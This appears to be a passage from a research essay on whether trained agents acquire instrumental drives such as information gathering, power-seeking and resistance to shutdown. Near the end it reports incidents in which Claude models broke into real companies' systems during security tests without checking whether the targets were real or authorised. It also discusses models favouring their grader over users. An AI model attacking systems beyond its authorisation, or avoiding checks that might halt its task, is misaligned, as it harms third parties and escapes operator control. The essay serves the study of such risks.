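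However, a preference for useless information may come from the pleasure of good news rather than a desire for knowledge. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that the symbol for a large drink might please a monkey more than the symbol for a small one disappoints it. If good news felt like +1 and bad news like −0.5, and both were equally likely, the informative colour would be worth 0.25 on average, while the meaningless symbol would be worth nothing. *The value of what's to come*, a brain-imaging study of people, offers another explanation, linking the liking for advance information to the pleasure of looking forward to a reward.

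There is also some evidence for real curiosity. *To know or not to know?*, a review of such experiments in animals, reports that monkeys and people want advance information more when they are more uncertain, as they would if they wanted to resolve the uncertainty.

The monkeys also gave up nothing to get their information, but Singh and colleagues mention experiments in which rats crossed electrified grids to explore new places and other monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A new place might contain food or an escape route, so the rats' information could have been useful. The monkeys at the window came closest to working for information they had no use for.

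An animal that has learned to like a signal because it leads to food stops liking it when food no longer follows, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal. Psychologists took this as further evidence that exploration is rewarding in itself. This evidence does not carry over to a trained network whose weights no longer change, because a habit in such a network will last as long as a final goal would, unless the agent can unlearn the habit through its memory.

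### Why training should remove useless looking

A Bayes-optimal agent stops gathering information when it is no longer useful. Training on task reward pushes an agent towards the same policy wherever gathering useless information lowers its total reward, because each update should then make that behaviour a little less likely.

Two results from other experiments fit this. HyperX stopped exploring Norman and Clune's treasure rooms as its bonus shrank, and the models that Ye and colleagues trained on task success became worse at exploring when they had no task. An agent that had come to want knowledge for its own sake should have used that freedom to explore. In both cases, training seems to have removed a tendency to explore without replacing it.

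Small changes to training can also correct a wrong goal. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at going to the coin itself. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar contrast to teach language models when to stop asking questions. The researchers took medical conversations in which one answer made a correct diagnosis much more likely, and replaced that question and answer with a less useful exchange. The model learned from worked examples to stop after the original conversation and continue after the altered one. Since the two were otherwise the same, it couldn't succeed with a habit such as stopping after five questions. After training on these pairs, the model gathered information more efficiently and made more accurate diagnoses.

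### When training leaves it in place

This argument is good when gathering information lowers the agent's reward and the agent does it often in training. It is much weaker when training is short, when gathering information lowers reward only slightly, or when conditions change after training.

Suppose that in one training block out of a hundred, the agent learns at the start what arm B is. In those blocks, an agent that tests B anyway averages a reward of 7.24, and one that uses what it learned averages 7.6. Across all blocks, the unnecessary tests lower the average reward by 0.0036, or about 0.05%. By comparison, the reward in an ordinary block is either 10 or 5.4, depending on luck. So small a loss is detectable in principle, but detecting it may take a very long time, and designers usually stop training when the score stops rising noticeably.

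The coin was a much easier case to correct than the cheese in a maze. An agent that missed the coin lost the whole reward of 10, so even 2% of levels provided a strong signal. In the maze, the researchers trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, then in gradually larger regions around it, and the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

Ding and colleagues' agent always ran a test first, even though its training included tasks in which guessing first would have been better. The habit persisted because it reduced the agent's reward only slightly. A trained agent that also received estimates of the likely format, and varied its approach, earned only about 3.5% more.

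If looking doesn't reduce an agent's reward, training does nothing to discourage it. An agent that reads every sign it passes earns exactly as much as one that reads only the useful signs, so any habit of reading useless signs that the network happens to acquire will survive any amount of training. Deducting 0.01 from this agent's reward for reading a sign would be informative, because training has never taught it whether reading signs is worth a loss of reward.

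A change of conditions is the hardest problem, because an agent can perform perfectly in training and still fail when conditions change. An agent trained only with ten pulls has never had to decide how to use just one. If it uses a single pull to test B, it loses reward, but no loss in training could have taught it not to, and more training with ten pulls would not help. It may test B out of habit, because information has become a final goal, or because it failed to notice that the game is shorter.

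A direct test could therefore be a version of the keys and chests game in which information plays the role of the keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level of the original game distinguishing if an agent that also values keys would behave noticeably differently in it from one that values only chests. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing, and most with 3 keys and 10 chests are not.

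Researchers could train one group of agents only on tasks where every clue is useful, and another on a mixture where many clues slightly reduce reward and don't help. They could then offer both groups clues that the agents have good reason to think useless, deducting 0.01 from reward per clue at first and more later. If only the first group took the clues, the likely explanation would be that its training had never taught it to tell useful clues from useless ones. If the second group also took them, even after many blocks in which doing so had lowered its reward, the researchers could give it the answers in advance. If the agents still took the clues, they would be acting out of habit. But if they stopped taking those clues, yet continued to give up reward for clues they had not seen and found new ways to get them, they would be the first good candidates for valuing information for its own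 sake.

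## Does this show that instrumental drives arise whether or not designers build them in?

The experiments show that a tendency to gather information can arise without a designer rewarding it. They are much weaker evidence that other drives will arise in the same way. An *instrumental drive* is a lasting tendency to pursue something because it helps with other goals. An agent can have an instrumental drive to gather information without valuing information for its own sake, so the lack of evidence that these agents value it that way doesn't settle whether they have the drive.

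### The argument in four premises

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to survive, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in 2012 under the name *instrumental convergence*. He argued that many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue self-preservation, goal-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Of these, information gathering is closest to cognitive enhancement.

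Omohundro and Bostrom were reasoning about what intelligent agents would do in general. Emergent exploration could add evidence from trained agents, through an argument with four premises:

1. Information helps with most tasks that hide something from the agent.
2. Training on such tasks selects for seeking information.
3. The same goes for other useful means, such as resources, open options and continued operation.
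4. What training selects persists outside training.

If all four are true, trained agents will acquire drives that no designer rewarded.

### Does information help with most tasks?

According to Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, whatever the agent's goal is. This strongly supports the first premise when information is free. The theorem also clarifies what "helps" means. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's kind of argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Decision theory has such an account for information, because it defines the value of information as a gain in expected reward.

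Gathering information usually takes time or other resources, though, and then an agent may be better off without it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to get it would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to make itself smarter or hoard resources first, because either would delay the delivery.

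A small calculation shows how much this distinction matters for information. Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and an agent must go left or right. To represent a goal we know nothing about, draw the reward for each of the four combinations of coin and direction at random between 0 and 1. For half of all goals drawn this way, the same direction is best however the coin landed, so looking under the cup has no value. For the other half, looking is worth half the smaller of the two differences in reward between left and right. If looking costs $c$ in reward, it is worthwhile for a share of goals equal to

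$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2c)^4$$

| Cost of looking | Share of goals for which looking raises expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 20% |

Even when the penalty for gathering the information is small, the agent has no reason to gather it under most of these goals. The figures depend on how much the agent can do with the answer. With ten directions instead of two, information that carries no penalty raises expected reward for 90% of goals, and its average value across all goals rises from 0.05 to about 0.10. The first premise is therefore reasonable for tasks with many possible actions and a small penalty for gathering information, but it fails when the only hidden facts have no bearing on what to do.

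### Does training select for seeking it?

Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed task shows that training can select for seeking information even when doing so reduces immediate reward. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report similar evidence from a less artificial task in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They trained recurrent networks to find food and survive in a simulated world, and the networks developed structured exploration, remembered food patches and planned ahead implicitly. But in Norman and Clune's treasure rooms, training taught agents to stay still even though there was plenty of useful information to find. So the premise that instrumental drives arise whether or not designers build them in is true of only some training, even when the best possible policy would explore.

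One objection is that agents learn to gather information only where it helps them earn reward, so they have a set of local skills and no general drive. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model of a policy shaped by human rewards. In each situation, how often the policy performs the task converges to how often people reward it there. An information-gathering habit that followed this pattern would disappear wherever it was never rewarded. However, the result assumes that the environment stays the same for long enough, and it doesn't establish what the policy does in new situations.

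Varied training may favour general strategies over local ones. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay on how training selects ways of thinking, explains how this could happen. *Physics of RL* is about *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about how to get reward and acts accordingly, but the model in the essay could describe any strategy that helps in many environments. In one environment, let $p$ be the chance that the agent uses the general strategy, $g$ its expected reward when it does, and $\ell$ its expected reward when it relies on local skills. Its expected reward is then

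$$J = p\,g + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Training pushes the agent towards the general strategy in proportion to $p(1-p)(g-\ell)$. This push is weak when the agent rarely uses the strategy, so local skills may catch up before the agent learns to use it often. The push disappears once $\ell$ equals $g$.

Training in more environments can change the outcome. If $p$ is 0.01 and the strategy is worth an extra 0.5 in reward, one environment gives a push of about 0.005. A hundred such environments give a combined push of about 0.5 if learning about the strategy transfers fully. Local skills don't build up this way, because a skill learned in one environment is of little use in the others. The result depends on the general strategy being better on average and transferring at least as well as local skills do.

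Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops this idea into a framework for measuring what makes a trait spread, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it across several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

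Gathering information is a plausible example of such a strategy. Reading the instructions or checking what is in a room helps in many tasks, so experience in each could strengthen the same habit. But the prediction isn't specific to information gathering, and reward-seeking might make a separate drive for it unnecessary. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. An agent that sought reward directly would gather information only when it expected a benefit.

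Evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test that uses invented documents to teach a model that its grader wants one thing and another authority, such as its users, wants something else. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided with the grader more often. The blogger vigji tried the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Perhaps only some kinds of training favour general strategies.

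Training on varied tasks also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn a single strategy for all of them. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that training on a changing mixture of objectives can produce generalists, policies that switch with the context, or strategies that keep replacing one another. The result depends partly on how easily the agent can tell the training environments apart. An agent that could always recognise tasks with hidden information might explore thoroughly only on those tasks.

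### Reward is not the optimization target

Alex Turner, known for theorems about power-seeking, raised a more basic objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it. A trained agent therefore doesn't necessarily pursue reward, and one can't predict its behaviour just by working out what would earn the most reward.

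This objection only slightly weakens the case for information gathering. In the successful experiments, agents gathered information during training, earned more reward as a result and became more likely to do it again. This explanation doesn't require that they wanted the reward. The treasure rooms even support Turner's point, because the agents didn't learn to explore there even though exploring would have earned more reward.

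Extending the results on exploration to other instrumental drives faces a serious problem when training never gives an agent a chance to practise those drives. If no training task allows the agent to prevent its own shutdown, training can't directly strengthen any behaviour that does so. The agent may have learned something more general, such as removing whatever blocks its progress, and then apply it to an attempt to switch it off. But that needs separate evidence, which experiments on exploration in bandits and mazes don't provide.

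### Do power and resources follow the same rule?

The best-known mathematical support for the third premise comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measure it by averaging over possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

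Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return the agent can get from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts the starting state's reward because the agent can't control being there, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state has a POWER of 2/3 if the agent can choose between staying there and moving to one other state where it then stays.

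The main argument is about symmetry. Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward in the long run. Going left leads to one place where it can stay for good, while going right leads to a choice of three. If a set of rewards makes left the best choice, swapping the reward on the left with any of the three on the right makes right the best choice. So if the four rewards all differ, right is best in three-quarters of the ways of arranging them.

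If going left means being switched off, most of these reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. A player who dies stays in a "game over" state, while one who survives can end up in thousands of other states. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy is therefore to avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

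Turner and colleagues state several limits on their results, which concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Real agents rarely have optimal policies or see everything. "Most reward functions" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, which isn't how designers choose them. They also give an example in which moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

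These theorems don't cover information gathering, because they assume that the agent sees everything and so has nothing to find out. Making the agent's belief part of the state, as in the Bayes-adaptive framework, wouldn't solve this, because swapping rewards between states would then make some rewards depend on what the agent believes, which would amount to an intrinsic bonus. The case that information gathering arises instrumentally has to rest on Good's theorem and on experiments, and neither implies anything about power.

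Gallow instead asks what an ideally rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and give it more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Having more choices later is different from having power in the usual sense, though the two can overlap in a particular decision. The result on preserving desires is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

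Other philosophers have reached conclusions close to Gallow's view that instrumental convergence has only "grains of truth". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far a range of power-seeking theorems bear on existential risk from AI.

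The strength of a drive matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, since it may also care somewhat about the people in them. Similarly, an agent willing to give up 0.01 in reward to read a sign has a much weaker drive for information than one that would abandon its task to read it.

Defenders of convergence can reply that trained agents don't have random goals, and that the tasks people choose may favour resources and survival more than random goals would. Many games require both. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to lock up boxes and ramps, and Langosco and colleagues' maze agent collected more keys than it could use. These small examples of agents learning from task reward alone to acquire something useful give the third premise some support.

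That support doesn't extend to power over people or resistance to shutdown. The agents in those experiments secured particular objects within a single attempt because doing so had earned reward in training. Dying in a video game ends an attempt that could have earned more reward, but an operator's decision to switch off a trained agent is a different situation, and playing the game may do little to prepare the agent to either resist or accept it.

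### Does the tendency persist?

A network with fixed weights keeps its policy, so anything that training selects persists in that sense. The fourth premise depends on whether the agent applies the policy in new conditions, and whether it does so when the behaviour no longer helps.

There is good evidence that information gathering carries over to new tasks where it is useful. AdA experimented in tasks with unfamiliar combinations of rules, and Paprika improved a language model's play on bandit problems by training it on other games. There is much less evidence that information gathering persists when the information is useless. Ding and colleagues' model kept testing file formats when doing so was not worthwhile, but it already did this before reinforcement learning.

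Some recent accidents show how capable models behave when an important fact is irrelevant to their task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The most important thing for it to find out before attacking anything was therefore whether its surroundings were real.

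Claude Mythos 5 made little effort to find out whether its surroundings were real or simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described what it saw as part of a simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question. It never ran a systematic test, and several times it noted that its next step would work either way.

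This looks like an agent that gathers information for its task and gives little weight to the rest. Whether the network was real made no difference to whether an attack would retrieve the secret. When Anthropic replayed one of the model's early decisions with stronger evidence that the network was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the test environment in roughly 45% of replays, much as before. The information hardly changed what the model did, so by the standard definition it had almost no value to the model.

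Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when a line in the output stated outright that the target was on the public internet. It stopped trying to upload its malicious software by the original route. A decisive test might therefore have stopped the attack, which would have made the task harder to complete. An agent that is trying to finish a task and expects a discovery to stop it has a reason not to look, and Good's theorem doesn't apply to such an agent. The assessment doesn't establish that Mythos 5 was avoiding the answer for this reason, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

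Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, and almost never checked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often, so checking could have changed its choice. An internal research model spent a lot of time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most of Anthropic's replays it carried on attacking.

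These cases are evidence against a general drive to find things out, or at least against one strong enough to interrupt a task. They are not evidence against instrumental information gathering, because all these models investigated what they needed for their attacks. The evidence is limited to a few unusual runs, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify what the models had written. The models had also learned from text and from many kinds of training, so the incidents can't show what task reward alone would have produced. The research model's behaviour shows that an agent may investigate thoroughly and still interpret the results in favour of carrying on.

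### Is information a special case?

Information has several advantages over the other items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Free information can't make an ideal agent worse off, but extra options can. Gallow notes that they take more effort to choose from and may cause resentment among those who have fewer. Looking also often takes little effort, so an agent can start doing it by chance early in training and lose little while it learns to use the results.

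The main advantage information gathering has over other instrumental drives is that training rewards it more often. In almost every realistic task, the agent lacks some useful information, such as the position of a cup or the cause of a software bug, and it will do better if it looks for it. Few training tasks let an agent gain lasting power over anyone, keep resources after the task ends or stop someone switching it off. If selection depends on what earns reward in training, information gathering should emerge sooner and more widely than these other behaviors, so its emergence is poor evidence that they will follow.

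One objection is that future agents may train on longer, more open-ended tasks, such as running a business, in which money, access and staying in operation help as regularly as information does now. The difference between information and power would then shrink, but this would be a consequence of the tasks, and designers could foresee it by listing what those tasks reward. The objection is a good reason to pay attention to training tasks, but it doesn't strengthen existing exploration experiments as evidence about power.

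### What designers can change

An agent may gather information even without an intrinsic bonus. To predict whether it will, a designer has to look at the tasks, the agent's memory and how far ahead training assigns credit, as well as the reward.

The hidden coin shows how these factors interact. If the agent makes one choice and looking reduces its reward by 0.1, looking is worthwhile for 20% of random goals. If the coin stays the same for a block of ten choices, the reduction is only 0.01 per choice and the share rises to 46%. The agent gets this benefit only if it can remember the coin, and it learns to look reliably only if training credits the look with the reward from later choices. Designers usually add longer memory and longer blocks to make an agent more capable, but these also increase the reward it can gain by investigating.

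Shortening the memory or the horizon is a crude way to prevent unwanted investigation, because it removes useful investigation too. It might not stop all investigation, since Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agent still tried different arms when training gave it no credit for later pulls. Adding training tasks in which investigating reduces reward and reveals nothing useful is more precise, provided that the total reduction is large enough to affect training. These tasks also have to resemble the situations in which the designer wants restraint, or the agent may learn to tell the two apart.

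Designers may also want an agent to check things that its task doesn't reward, such as whether a system is real or whether the agent has permission to use it. Suppose checking lowers reward by 0.01, and failing to check lowers it by 1 in one training task out of a thousand. Checking then prevents an average loss of only 0.001, so training will discourage it. If checking matters in one task out of fifty, it prevents an average loss of 0.02 and training will favour it. Raising the penalty from 1 to 20 in the one-in-a-thousand case would have the same average effect, but the agent would have far fewer chances to learn from it.

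Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one. It also found that including more alignment training environments in reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the models hadn't trained on. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here, so we can't easily tell how they would treat the same evidence on a real network.
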